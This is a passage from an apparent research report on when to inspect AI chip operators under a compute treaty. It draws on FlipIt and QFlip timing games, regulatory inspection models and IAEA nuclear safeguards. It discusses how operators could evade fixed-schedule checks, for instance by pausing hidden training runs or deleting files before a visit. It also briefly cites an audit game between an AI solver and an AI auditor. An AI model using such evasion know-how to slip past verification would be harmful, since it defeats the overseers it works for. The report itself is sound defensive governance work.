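Roy and colleagues also include the cost of developing an attack, which the attacker pays once for all devices with the same weakness. AI data centres hold thousands of nearly identical chips, so a method that deceives one might deceive them all. Roy and colleagues' formula, like the one for repeated checks, assumes independence, so a shared failure would make it too optimistic.

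That model has no clock. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, made timing the whole game. A defender and an attacker compete for a resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can seize it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, but neither sees the other's moves as they happen. Each player's score is

share of time in control − cost of a move × moves per unit of time.

van Dijk and colleagues suggest cloud audits as one application. A customer's move is an audit that forces the provider to deliver the promised service, and the provider's move is to cut the service secretly again. A verifier and a chip operator could play a similar game over whether the chips are doing permitted work.

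If the attacker gets no information during the game, a defender should move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that this beats any other schedule with the same average rate and intervals drawn independently from one distribution. In the 24-hour example, a cheat who doesn't know when the last check happened and starts the violation at a random moment is certain to be caught under fixed daily checks. Under a memoryless schedule, the chance is only 63%, because random intervals waste some checks by placing them close together.

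The result reverses if the attacker learns, each time it moves, when the defender last moved. If the defender moves at regular intervals, the attacker can then work out the whole schedule and seize the resource immediately after each move. The defender almost never controls the resource, and every move still reduces its net benefit. If the defender's intervals are memoryless, the information doesn't help the attacker, whose best reply is to move at regular intervals or give up.

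The defender can also make the attacker give up by moving often enough. Suppose a move is worthwhile to the attacker only if it gains more than k units of time in control. An attacker that sees the defender's last move will then quit if the defender moves more than once every k units of time, at either regular or memoryless intervals. If stopping and restarting hidden work set a chip operator back by the equivalent of ten minutes of computing, the verifier would have to check about every ten minutes. Automated reports could be that frequent, but inspectors could not visit that often.

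FlipIt has no fines, so the defender can make attacks unprofitable only by taking back the resource often. If each detected violation carried a penalty, a verifier could deter the same operator with far fewer checks.

Van Dijk and colleagues also simulated a defender who waits a fixed time after each move and then adds a memoryless delay. This defender scored 15% to 140% higher than one on a purely memoryless schedule. When the attacker's moves were penalized twice as heavily as the defender's, for instance, the defender's score rose from 0.50 to 0.72, and the defender moved about once every 18 units of time instead of once every 10.

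A minimum gap helps here, although it gave the cheat a safe window in the earlier example. This is probably because the attacker in FlipIt can find out when the defender last moved only by making a move that lowers its own score, and by then part of the window may have passed. A chip operator sees each request as soon as it arrives, without any penalty, and can use the whole window every time. A minimum gap would do less harm if chips measured themselves without their owners noticing.

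The attacker in these proofs already knows what kind of schedule it faces. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) built a program that started with no information about its opponent and learned by trial and error. Each time the program moved, it received the time of the opponent's last move. Against an opponent that moved every 50 time steps, it learned to move immediately afterwards. It came close to the best possible score after 8,000 to 64,000 steps, or 160 to 1,280 of the opponent's moves, depending on how much it experimented. If those moves were hourly checks, the program would need about one week to two months.

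The program also did well against opponents whose intervals were random but clustered around an average. Against intervals spread evenly over a limited range, it scored 15% higher than an older strategy, Greedy, which was given the exact probabilities of the opponent's intervals from the start. Against memoryless intervals, the program did best when it ignored the opponent's last move and timed each move from its own previous one. Oakley and Oprea found that learning this could take up to about four million steps when moves carried a high penalty. A verifier that checks on fixed dates shouldn't take comfort from these learning times, because a person reading a log of past checks would notice a regular interval after three or four.

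## Three economic models of random and fixed inspection times

In FlipIt, the defender's best timing depended on whether the attacker could see its last move. Economists who model regulators and firms have found other reasons to prefer fixed or random dates. In two of the three models below, the inspector commits to a policy, meaning it announces a rule at the start and follows it even when skipping a visit would save money. In the third, the inspector cannot commit, which is the main reason its dates are fixed.

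### Inspecting to motivate and inspecting to learn

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator and a firm whose product is either good or bad. Shocks arrive at rate λ and reset the quality. The product is more likely to come out good if the firm is making more effort when the shock arrives. Effort costs the firm k per unit. The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that the product is good. An inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the true quality to everyone. There are no fines, so a firm that neglects quality risks only its reputation.

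Let r be the rate at which the firm discounts future income, and T the time until the next inspection. Full effort is worthwhile only if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ.

The left side measures how much the next inspection matters today. It falls as the inspection gets further away, because the firm discounts the future and because another shock may wipe out the effect of today's effort before the inspection.

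With a memoryless schedule averaging m inspections a year, the left side equals m/(m + r + λ), so shirking stops being profitable once m reaches (r + λ)q/(1 − q). With fixed dates, the longest gap between inspections that keeps the firm working is ln(1/q)/(r + λ).

One of Varas and colleagues' examples has r = 0.1, λ = 1 and k = 0.5, which makes q 0.55. If the unit of time is a year, the formulas give these schedules:

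| Policy | Average gap | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 8.9 months | 1.34 |
| 58 days without inspections, then a mixture | 8.7 months | 1.37 |
| Fixed dates | 6.5 months | 1.84 |

Fixed dates require 37% more inspections than a memoryless schedule, in which inspections occur at random at a constant rate. With fixed dates, the firm has the least incentive to make an effort just after an inspection, so the regulator has to set the gap short enough to motivate it at that moment. As the next inspection approaches, the firm has more incentive than it needs, so some of the regulator's spending on inspections is wasted. A memoryless schedule gives the firm just enough incentive at all times.

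The regulator may also want the information for its own sake, for example to steer parents towards good schools. It would learn almost nothing new by inspecting again the next day, but its knowledge goes out of date over the months. If the firm would make an effort anyway, the best policy is to inspect on fixed dates, timed so that enough uncertainty has built up before each inspection.

Varas and colleagues show that when the regulator needs both to motivate firms and to learn about them, the best policy can mix fixed and random inspection times. After an inspection, each firm gets a fixed holiday from further inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times, at a constant rate. In their example the holiday lasts 58 days (0.16 years), and their formula implies that the regulator inspects about 24% of firms as soon as their holiday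 ends. The mixture needs hardly any more inspections than the memoryless schedule.

A holiday from inspections resembles the minimum gap that let a chip operator work undetected for 12 hours after every check. The holiday is safe in this model because neglect affects quality for long enough that the next inspection may reveal it. As quality becomes more short-lived, the best policy approaches a purely random one. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of something to inspect at random, since a kitchen can clean up for a visit it knows about.

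### Work that brings breakthroughs or prevents breakdowns

*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when employers should evaluate their staff, points to a model by Ball and Knoepfle in which the right timing of inspections depends on what the inspected party's work is meant to achieve. An agent runs a project and earns income for as long as it lasts. Working makes a breakthrough more likely, and shirking makes a breakdown more likely. Either event ends the project. An inspection reveals whether the agent has ever shirked, and if so the inspector shuts the project down. The agent gets more from shirking than from working, so the inspector looks for the cheapest policy that keeps the agent working.

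Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at rate λ_G while the agent works and breakdowns at rate λ_B while it shirks. If λ_G is larger, as it might be for an entrepreneur trying to invent something, fixed inspections are cheapest. If λ_B is larger, as it might be for a guard at a nuclear plant, memoryless inspections are cheapest. If the rates are equal, the two policies cost the same. The inspection rate at which shirking stops paying is

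γ = (λ_B + r)(U_0 − U_1)/U_1,

where U_1 is the value to the agent of always working and U_0 the value of always shirking if nobody ever inspected.

This is because a guard who neglects the plant may well face a breakdown before any distant inspection, so that inspection hardly worries him. Some chance of an inspection today worries him more than the certainty of one next year. But the inspector can't visit only very early or very late, because a guard who got past the early date would know he was safe for a long time, whereas a constant rate of inspection means he could be inspected at any moment.

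An entrepreneur who shirks delays the breakthrough and so expects to still be working on the project on the inspection date. An honest entrepreneur may succeed before then, in which case the inspector doesn't need to visit. A fixed date some way off therefore deters shirking, often without an inspection taking place.

The answer changes somewhat if shirking only sometimes leaves evidence. A second inspection soon after the first would then mostly repeat its result, so the inspector should space them out. Fixed dates become best even for some tasks that mainly prevent breakdowns. If breakdowns matter enough, the best policy is a quiet period followed by random inspections, much like the mixture in Varas and colleagues' model, although the inspector here doesn't value information for its own sake. If an agent can quickly remove the evidence by behaving well before a visit, random timing is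 best again.

### Self-reports and an inspector who might not turn up

The third model, from *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), adds reports from the firm to the regulator on whether it is complying with a rule. The firm tries to comply but sometimes fails. The regulator can inspect the firm and impose fines, up to the point where the firm would rather close.

In the best arrangement for the regulator, it inspects at fixed intervals while the firm reports that it is complying. A firm that admits a breach pays a fine immediately and a further charge until it has fixed the problem. The regulator stops inspecting that firm because it has already confessed. If an inspector catches a firm lying, the firm gets the maximum penalty.

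The fine for an admitted breach rises with the time since the last inspection. Otherwise a firm might keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next visit. The EPA similarly reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early.

Achim and Knoepfle attribute the advantage of fixed dates to the regulator's inability to commit to inspections, rather than to the confessions. If everyone reports honestly, each inspection costs money and confirms what the regulator already knows, so the regulator is tempted to skip it. When the date is fixed, the firm notices a missed visit at once, concludes that the regulator isn't inspecting and stops making an effort, so the regulator turns up to avoid this. When the date is random, the firm can't tell a skipped visit from an ordinary gap.

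A regulator that could commit would do better with random visits. Suppose that full compliance costs a firm $1 million a year, shocks arrive once a year on average, and full effort gives a 90% chance of being compliant after each shock. The discount rate is 10% and the worst possible penalty is worth $24.4 million. Achim and Knoepfle's formulas then give these results:

- Without commitment, the regulator has to inspect a firm that reports compliance about once every two years. The initial fine for admitting a breach rises from nothing just after an inspection to $9.3 million just before the next.
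- With commitment, one random inspection every ten years on average is enough, and there is no initial fine, only a yearly charge until the firm is compliant again.

The difference grows as firms become able to move in and out of compliance faster. If a firm can break the rule and correct the violation within days, fixed inspections must be extremely frequent to deter it. Their cost therefore rises without limit as compliance can change faster, while the cost of random inspections falls.

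Other research suggests exceptions. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), which also models a principal that pays to inspect an agent, found settings in which random inspection helps even a principal that cannot commit to a probability of inspecting. Achim and Knoepfle report that Kim's *Time to Come Clean?* (2015) studied a regulator that commits to an inspection policy. It found that random inspections are best when fines are high enough to make firms disclose their breaches, and periodic inspections are best when fines are too low to do so.

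### The gain from a finished model

None of these models is about AI chips, so applying them to a hidden training run is an inference. The models of Varas and colleagues and of Achim and Knoepfle fit such a run only loosely. In both, a firm that shirks saves a little effort each day, whereas most of the gain from a hidden run may come when the AI model is finished.

The breakthrough and breakdown model comes closer to the chip case, because shirking in it can end the contest. Finishing a hidden training run would do the same, since later inspections have much less power over an owner that already has the trained AI model. This resembles a breakdown, except that the owner wants it to happen.

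Suppose an owner has a lawful business worth V, which it loses if an inspector catches it cheating. It would gain G from a hidden run that takes D days on average but finishes at an unpredictable time. If the owner could keep its lawful business after finishing undetected, the formula for γ reduces to G/(V × D) inspections a day. With a gain of $100 million, a business worth $500 million and the 116-day run in Gloria Z's example, one random inspection every 580 days on average would be enough to deter the run. Fixed inspections would have to come every 204 days, assuming a discount rate of 10%.

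Real training runs are more predictable than that, since an engineer can estimate how long a given number of operations will take. If the run takes exactly 116 days and every inspection during it reveals it, a memoryless schedule with an average gap of A days has a detection probability of 1 − e^(−116/A). This has to exceed the deterrence threshold, G/(G + V), because an owner caught before the end doesn't get the model. For a gain of $100 million:

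| What a caught owner loses | Deterrence threshold | Longest average gap, memoryless | Longest gap, fixed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17% | 636 days | just under 116 days |
| $300 million | 25% | 403 days | just under 116 days |
| $58 million | 63% | 116 days | just under 116 days |
| $25 million | 80% | 72 days | just under 116 days |

Random inspections need far fewer visits than fixed dates when the owner has a lot to lose from being caught. When the owner would lose less than about 58% of what it would gain by cheating, fixed dates need fewer visits. Fixed dates work even without a penalty, because an inspector always arrives before the run is finished. This could matter for governments, which are hard to punish.

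The results in the fixed-date column depend on three conditions that may well fail. The verifier must be able to stop a run it finds. The owner must be unable to pause the run and hide the traces before a visit, or fixed-date inspections will catch nothing. And the unfinished model must be worth little, since an owner caught on day 115 might already have copied a model nearly as good as the final one. Random dates are therefore the safer choice for workloads.

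A verifier might still want fixed dates for its own reasons. A government that limits its own AI development under a treaty would want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, even if its inspections deterred nobody. Varas and colleagues recommend periodic reviews for gathering this kind of information.

### Commitment, evidence and punishment for chip owners

Commitment should be easiest for remote attestation. Each request costs little, so the verifier has little reason to skip one, and a computer can keep checking at the set probability without getting tired or giving in to pressure. Inspectors who visit buildings are more likely to miss scheduled checks, as the police in Rajasthan did. A treaty body might also cancel visits because its budget shrank or a powerful member complained.

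Achim and Knoepfle suggest two remedies. The first is to separate the people who schedule inspections from the people who carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national regulator, BaFin, decides on the audits and the Bundesbank conducts them, so the office that decides on an audit saves nothing by skipping it. The second is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results. With only 50 chip operators, a few missed visits could look like chance, so the first remedy seems more promising. The verifier could also promise a fixed total number of visits each year and draw only the sites and dates at random, but if it used up its visits by November, operators could predict that none would come in December.

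All three models rely heavily on inspections revealing past behavior. In the basic breakthrough and breakdown model, one visit exposes any shirking since the start. Signed reports reveal much less, and a memory snapshot might show what a chip is computing now, but not what it computed last week. If checks are this limited, the inspection-free period after each inspection in Varas and colleagues' model would let the owner cheat safely, just as a minimum gap between inspections would.

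Self-reporting would help with honest mistakes, such as moving a server without updating the register. A verifier could offer low fines for prompt reports so that inspectors don't have to find these errors. But an owner that is secretly training a forbidden model won't confess to it, and suspending all inspections after any confession would create a loophole. The loophole doesn't arise in Achim and Knoepfle's model, where there is only one thing to confess, but a chip owner could admit to a misplaced server, pay a small fine and go several months without visits. After a confession, the verifier should therefore suspend only its checks for the breach that the owner has admitted.

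The sanction also differs between the models, with a damaged reputation in the first, closure in the second and a fine in the third. In an earlier version of *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) count limits on trade or access to resources as fines, and mention disarmament treaties as a possible application. For a chip owner, the equivalent might be losing its licence or its supply of new chips. Varas and colleagues expect that adding fines to their model would favour fixed reviews, because the regulator would then need inspections less for motivation and more for information.

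Closure deters only an owner that values its future business. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) studies an employer that can choose any kind of monitoring but can punish only by dismissal. Under the best system, bad news about the worker arrives at random times, and the employer fires him as soon as it does. The longer the worker stays, the more he has to lose, so the employer can make the bad news rarer and more precise. Applied to chips, this would mean that the verifier checks established operators less often but needs stronger evidence to shut one down.

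That could be dangerous if the temptation grows too. An owner with a lawful business worth $500 million faces a threshold of 17% when the forbidden model is worth $100 million, but 80% when it is worth $2 billion. The owner may also have less future business to lose as time passes. Cetemen and colleagues show that when an employer can pay only limited bonuses, the prospect of later work becomes a reward in itself, and this reward shrinks the longer the employer waits to hold a review. If the same owner earned $50 million a year and its licence had one year left, closure would cost it about $50 million, and the threshold for the $100 million model would rise to 67%. A verifier that relied on closure would have to check more often as licences neared their end, or renew them well before they expired.

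## Short-notice random inspections under nuclear safeguards

The threat of closure deters a company that has future business to lose, but a government cannot be closed. The closest precedent for inspections under a treaty on AI chips is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For decades, the IAEA has used these measures, which include inspections, to verify that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

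### From a bomb's worth of material to a timetable

The IAEA plans its inspections around a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a nuclear explosive. It also estimates conversion time, how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
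| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times apply to a country that has already built the factories, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

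The IAEA uses these times to set deadlines for detecting a diversion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the deadlines determine how often the IAEA inspects. *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, by Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, describes a Japanese plant that handles plutonium oxide. The deadline there was one month, so inspectors made 11 visits a year, plus a longer stocktaking visit in the twelfth month.

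Even with monthly inspections, a country that took plutonium just after one inspection could have the bomb parts ready a week or more before the next.

For a forbidden training run, a significant quantity would correspond to an amount of computing, and conversion time to the length of the run. This is an inference from the nuclear case. If each inspection worked, a one-month deadline for detection would mean that inspectors found the 116-day run in Gloria Z's example when it was at most about a quarter finished, leaving the verifier nearly three months to stop it.

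### How many items to measure

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a store, so they draw a random sample. The IAEA's basic rule for its size is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

rounded up. N is the number of items, d is the number that a cheat would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. The rule follows from the fact that a sample of n leaves out any given item with probability 1 − n/N. It therefore leaves out all d falsified items with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

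Suppose a store has 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A cheat has to empty four of them to get 8 kg, so d is 4. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. The last column below uses the deterrence threshold G/(G + F) to show how large the penalty would have to be at each probability to deter a risk-neutral cheat who loses the material when caught. This column is not part of the IAEA's method.

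| Detection probability | Cans to measure, out of 200 | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 4 times the gain |
| 50% | 32 | the gain |
| 90% | 88 | one-ninth of the gain |

The cheat could instead take half a kilogram from each of 16 cans. A sample of only 27 cans would then have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, but the inspector would have to notice that a quarter of that can's contents was missing. The IAEA therefore distinguishes between gross defects, where most or all of the material is missing, partial defects, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. Inspectors can use a quick test on many items and a more precise test on a few.

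The formula also assumes that the instrument detects every falsified item it measures. If it detects only 80% of them, measuring 88 cans gives a detection probability of about 82% instead of 90%. More measurements can make up for random errors, but not for a systematic error, such as bad calibration that makes the instrument miss the same defect every time. A stolen signing key would cause the same kind of shared failure for chips.

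### Why inspectors began to arrive unannounced

Scheduled inspections became harder to afford as the nuclear industry grew. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), the separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium under inspection increased more than sixfold between 1984 and 2004, while the IAEA's safeguards budget barely doubled. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, trace how the IAEA and its advisers turned to random inspections to cover more plants with the same staff.

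Some forms of cheating also depend on knowing the inspection date. A country could borrow material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection, so that inspectors counted the same material twice. The IAEA's guidance on fuel fabrication plants lists simultaneous or random inspections as the answer to borrowing. Simultaneous inspections can require little extra inspector time. In a four-year Canadian trial, they took about eight extra inspection days a year, whereas checking every transfer between the plants would have taken 250 to 1,000 person-days.

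Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and an operator could rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make bomb material. In 1983 an international group called the Hexapartite Safeguards Project agreed that inspectors would visit the centrifuge halls unannounced, on average 4 to 12 times a year, depending on how long each plant would need to rearrange its centrifuges. Sanborn and Lu call this the first formal adoption of random inspections.

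At fuel plants, inspectors also wanted to check material that arrived and left between visits. Random visits can cover this material if the operator declares the contents of each item to an electronic mailbox, where it cannot change the entry later, and then keeps the item on site for an agreed period. An inspector who arrives during that period compares the item with its declaration. The operator must make each declaration before it knows whether an inspector will come, so any false entry might be detected.

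The results of field trials depended on how the inspections were designed and resourced. At a General Electric plant in 1989 and 1990, inspectors gave two hours' notice but had no mailbox, and the IAEA failed to cover all the material flow. A 1993 trial at a Westinghouse plant added the mailbox and made eight random inspections in about six months. It largely worked, although a small percentage of items left too soon to be checked. In Sweden, inspectors reached the process area within 30 minutes but lacked the resources to measure enough samples for an adequate detection probability.

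Routine inspections normally require at least 24 hours' notice at some facilities and a week at others, but the standard safeguards agreement lets the IAEA carry out a portion of them without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Inspectors may still have to wait at the gate. For example, the Swiss government's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021 (SaO)* (2021) requires operators to grant access within two hours.

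An operator given two hours' notice could not rebuild a hall of centrifuges but could easily stop a training run and delete the files. Unannounced visits to data centres would therefore work better for counting chips than for catching forbidden work, unless the chips had already sent the verifier records that the operator could not alter, for example through a mailbox of signed records.

### Random months or regular ones

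Safeguards researchers disagreed about whether randomly timed inspections detect diversions sooner than regular ones. Morton Canty and Rudolf Avenhaus considered an inspector who could visit a store of spent fuel at the start of any month but had only four visits a year. They assumed that the cheat had to choose a date before the year began, and found that drawing the months at random shortened the average time to detection. Jonathan Sanborn instead let the cheat wait and see when the inspectors came, as a chip operator could. He found that, for a wide class of inspection plans, random timing could not beat regular visits.

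If inspectors care about catching a diversion by a deadline rather than about the average delay, the best plan is to divide the year into periods as long as the deadline and give each the same chance of an inspection at its end. Suppose the deadline is three months and the inspector can make two visits a year on average. A 50% chance of a visit at the end of each quarter gives a 50% chance of catching any lasting diversion in time. A one in six chance every month uses the same number of visits but catches it in time only 42% of the time, because some visits fall close together.

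This works for spent fuel because missing fuel stays missing, whereas a chip operator could pause a hidden run on the four possible dates.

Randomness can also save effort by reducing the number of visits. To have a 50% chance of catching the diversion in the 200-can example each month, inspectors could visit every month and measure 32 cans, or visit in five months out of nine, chosen at random, and measure 88 cans each time. The second plan requires more measuring but less travel, so it takes less effort overall if getting to the plant and setting up takes more effort than measuring 38 cans. Sanborn and Lu report a similar argument from Ming-Shih Lu and Theodor Teichmann, who found that fewer, more thorough random inspections tend to take less effort because of this overhead.

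### What random inspections cost and achieve

At the Japanese plutonium plant, the 11 scheduled inspections took 154 person-days of inspectors' time a year, and the operator's staff spent more than twice that. The operator also stopped production for 22 days a year for them. Advance notice let the operator pack everything neatly into storage, which made the inspectors' work easier, but it would also have given a cheat time to prepare.

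Nagatani and colleagues proposed random inspections that would let the plant keep running. Inspectors would give notice at 8:30 a.m., before any material moved. The operator would send an itemised list within 20 minutes, and the inspectors would start measuring by 9:00. Material already being processed would stay under portable cameras until the inspectors could measure it.

The fixed hour is convenient, but an operator that has heard nothing by 8:31 knows that no such inspection is coming that day. This matters little for plutonium, which a cheat would need to keep for weeks, but it would be a serious weakness in checks for hidden computing, which could run every day from 8:31 until early the next morning.

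Japan and the IAEA later applied the idea to the whole site. Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues report in *The site approach* that the IAEA planned 30 to 36 random inspections a year there, with access within about two hours. Japan's own inspectors spent about 30% fewer person-days on inspections, and Kikuchi and colleagues thought the IAEA might save a similar share. Japan's actual saving was smaller, because two of its inspectors had to stand by in case the IAEA called an inspection.

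Unattended detectors made much of this possible by measuring almost all the plutonium that passed between parts of the site. Operators also sent in their accounts every week or month. Kikuchi and colleagues doubted that random inspections alone could meet the deadlines at a large plutonium plant.

Random inspections can also be replaced by scheduled ones to suit production. Ishiyama, Mukai and colleagues (2016), in *Operator's Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme against the Process Operation*, describe a plant on the same site that had to convert its stored plutonium solution into powder to avoid the risk of a hydrogen explosion. From March 2014 inspectors came on fixed days, and the operator compensated by providing better data more quickly. A company running an expensive, lawful training run would probably ask for the same concession.

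Inspectors have also saved some time at enrichment plants. The IAEA aims to have all the uranium flowing through a centrifuge plant available for checking and to verify at least 20% of it at random. It says short-notice or unannounced inspections with a mailbox can meet the same requirements in fewer days.

These figures measure cost and coverage. Nobody can measure deterrence here as the Danish and Chilean experiments did, because there are no counts of attempted diversions to compare. Individual inspections have succeeded, however. Inspectors on a surprise visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in January 2023 found changes that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) reports that the IAEA also detected uranium particles enriched to nearly 84% that month at the plant, which was producing 60% material.

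### An inspector who cannot commit

Game theorists have also studied an inspector who decides each time whether to inspect, rather than following a plan. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an early version in 1962, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than the other side has chances to cheat. If the inspector has one inspection for two months and uses it in the first, the other side can cheat safely in the second. If catching a violation matters as much to each side as missing one, the inspector should use the inspection in the first month only a third of the time. Michael Maschler, Avenhaus and others extended the analysis to cases where the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed.

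The paradox about penalties appears in the simplest game, with one visit and one chance to cheat. Suppose a visit costs the inspector $2 million and always stops a violation before it does harm. A violation that nobody stops costs the inspector $40 million. The operator gains $100 million by cheating undetected and loses $300 million if caught. In millions of dollars, the results are:

| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
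|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | inspector −2, operator 0 | inspector −2, operator −300 |
| Inspector stays away | inspector 0, operator 0 | inspector −40, operator +100 |

In the only equilibrium, the inspector chooses at random whether to visit and the operator chooses at random whether to cheat, each with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the operator always complies, the inspector saves money by staying away. The operator then cheats, so the inspector starts visiting and the operator complies again.

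Let p be the chance of a visit and q the chance of cheating. The operator is indifferent between cheating and complying when 100(1 − p) − 300p = 0, so p is 25%, which is the threshold G/(G + F). The inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying away when the $2 million cost of a visit equals the average harm from staying away, 40q, so q is 5%.

Tripling the penalty to $900 million lowers the chance of a visit to 100/1,000, or 10%, but the chance of cheating stays at 5%, because the operator's penalty does not appear in the inspector's equation. A heavier penalty would make the operator more cautious at the old inspection rate, but the inspector would then have less reason to visit and would cut back until cheating was as attractive as before. Undetected violations rise from 3.75% of occasions to 4.5%. In this game, cheating falls only if inspections become cheaper or the inspector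 has more to lose from missing a violation. If a visit cost $1 million, the chance of cheating would be 2.5%.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for two AI models in training, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. The solver's penalty affects only the audit rate. They point out that the equilibrium is generally unstable, so two sides that adjust gradually may not settle there.

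People do not behave quite as the game predicts. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), by the sociologist Heiko Rauhut, reports a laboratory experiment in which some players could steal from one another and others could pay to inspect them. Heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as predicted, but it also led to less stealing. One likely reason is that real players consider what they themselves stand to lose, while the predicted cheating rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. A large company with experience of its inspector might come closer to what the game predicts.

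The paradox disappears when the inspector can commit to an inspection rate. Maschler's inspector announces the probability of a visit in advance and keeps to it. In the example with the $300 million penalty, the inspector can announce a rate just above 25%, and the operator then does best by complying every time. Visits cost the inspector about $0.5 million on average, compared with average losses of $2 million in the equilibrium without commitment. Tripling the penalty now helps the inspector, because it lowers the required rate to just above 10% and the average cost to about $0.2 million.

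The IAEA comes fairly close to this position because it sets detection targets and schedules its work for each country in an annual plan. But it does not publish the plan, and Achim and Knoepfle's warning applies because a country cannot tell a skipped random inspection from an ordinary gap between inspections.

Researchers disagree about whether the IAEA should count deterrence as a reason to inspect less. *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* uses a version of Avenhaus and Canty's commitment game to argue that Japan's fuel plants might need a different number of random inspections once the calculation includes the deterrent effect of surprise. Kikuchi and colleagues cite 2002 IAEA guidelines that did not list fewer checks on declared material among the aims of unpredictability. The guidelines' approach seems better where the penalty is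 uncertain. A 25% chance of detection that relies on a $300 million penalty is too low if the penalty never comes, while a 50% chance of finding missing plutonium has some value even against a country that nobody can punish.

### The programme that Iraq did not declare

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and checked the reactor fuel there. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex they had been inspecting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

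More frequent inspections of the declared fuel would not have found Iraq's secret equipment. The sampling formula gives the chance of finding a falsified item among the N listed items, and this equipment was not on any list. Surprise inspections would not have found it either, because the inspectors would have gone to a different building.

Osabe and Okamura write in *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant* that Iraq and North Korea prompted the reforms that brought short-notice random inspections to their Japanese plant. Under the same reforms, countries that accept an Additional Protocol, an agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997, report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, including any building on a declared site at two hours' notice. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and analyse the dust for traces of enriched uranium, which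 can reveal undeclared work.

Once the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared material or activities, it can check some of the declared material less often. In Japan, the deadline for checking spent fuel went from three months to a year. Stolen spent fuel is of little use to a country without a hidden plant to extract the plutonium, so frequent counting is less urgent when the IAEA is confident that no such plant exists.

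The same trade could work for AI chips. A chip that disappears from a registered data centre is useful for forbidden work only if the owner has somewhere to run it. If a verifier had good evidence, perhaps from factory records and electricity use, that there were no secret data centres, it could reasonably count registered chips less often.

### Penalties that depend on other governments

The IAEA cannot fine a country, but it reports violations to its Board of Governors, a group of member states, which can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions. The penalty F therefore depends on what other governments are willing to do, which may change between the violation and the vote.

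If governments may not act on a confirmed violation, deterring cheating takes a higher chance of detection, just as it does when conviction is uncertain in Becker's model. In the example with a $300 million penalty, the required chance rises from 25% to 50% if governments act on half of the confirmed violations and the cheat otherwise keeps the gain. If they act on a quarter or fewer, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

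Inspections also depend on the inspected country's consent. In late December 2002, North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras that the IAEA had installed at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the last two inspectors, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*. North Korea acted openly, so no inspection schedule could have deterred it. The tampering and expulsions still gave other countries a clear warning.

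Iran's case is more ambiguous. The surprise visit to Fordow did not stop enrichment there. Murphy (2024), in *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*, reports that Iran later agreed to more frequent and intensive checks at the plant. A week earlier, the IAEA had reported that Iran was raising its output of 60% enriched uranium from 5–7 kg a month to at least 35 kg. Iran has also refused to hand over camera recordings from centrifuge factories, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* concludes that the IAEA has lost knowledge of essential parts of the programme. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared stocks, the less assurance it could give that none had gone to weapons.

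An agreement on AI chips would face the same difficulty if each penalty needed a fresh political decision. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes both scheduled and unannounced inspections among its options and stresses that detection has to lead to investigation and enforcement. The countries that make advanced chips could make the penalty more certain by agreeing beforehand to suspend deliveries to any operator that refuses an inspection or fails to explain a bad result. Suspending deliveries would not require a Security Council vote, but it would deter an operator that needs new chips every year much more than one that has already stockpiled enough for the forbidden run.

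## Sampling chips and workloads for a forbidden training run

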